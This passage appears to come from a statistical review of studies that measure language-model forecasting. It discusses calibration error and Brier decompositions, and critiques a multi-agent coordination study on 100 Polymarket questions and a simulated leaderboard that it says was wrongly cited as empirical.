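| Calibration error | 0.023 (0.016–0.034) | 0.012 (0.007–0.021) |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

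The model may have seen the outcomes of the earlier events in training, so its information content could plausibly drop on the later ones. Li and colleagues conclude that its calibration improved on the later events. Both changes are only about two standard errors, and the two periods contain different questions, so pairing questions cannot reduce the noise.

With ten bins and 1,500 questions, sampling noise would add only about 0.001 to the calibration error, so most of the measured 0.012 is probably real. The bootstrap intervals are also biased upward, because each bootstrap sample adds more noise to the observed frequencies, which raises both parts. This may be why all four intervals extend further above the estimate than below it.

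Smaller studies give little information about the two parts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five ways of organizing several calls to Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 Polymarket questions. The model could look up past market prices but not search the web.

| Method | Information content | Calibration error | Brier score |
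|---|---|---|---|
| Research, analysis and forecast in sequence | 0.109 | 0.013 | 0.153 |
| Three independent answers, combined | 0.110 | 0.020 | 0.159 |
| A planner with three specialists | 0.112 | 0.025 | 0.162 |
| Three agents criticizing each other | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.170 |
| Three agents revising until they agree | 0.094 | 0.026 | 0.181 |

The market price scored 0.152. With ten bins and 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who used every bin would have a measured calibration error averaging 0.017, with a standard deviation of 0.008. All five figures are ordinary results for such a forecaster, so the study gives no good evidence that any of the methods is miscalibrated. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov warn that their bins are too small for precise estimates, but they still count three of their five predictions about the two parts as upheld.

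The total scores are only slightly more informative. On the 94 questions that all five methods answered, the smallest p-value from a paired t-test was 0.075. Three of the ten bootstrap intervals excluded zero at the 95% level, all for comparisons with the agents that revised until they agreed. No interval excluded zero at the 99% level. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that about 500 questions would settle the comparisons with that method, if the true differences are as large as the measured ones.

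*Foresight Arena* contains a similar table with the names of well-known language models, but its numbers are simulated and don't measure any real model. The coordination study mistakenly cites two of these simulated results as empirical observations. In the simulation, each agent makes about 350 forecasts. The best agent leads the market by 0.0049, with a standard error of 0.0036, so even its lead is unclear.

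The simulation also shows why the terms for variation within bins matter. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use ten bins and leave those terms out. For one agent, the three reported parts add up to 0.1988, but its Brier score is 0.1954. The difference of 0.0034 is almost as large as that agent's lead over the market, 0.0041.
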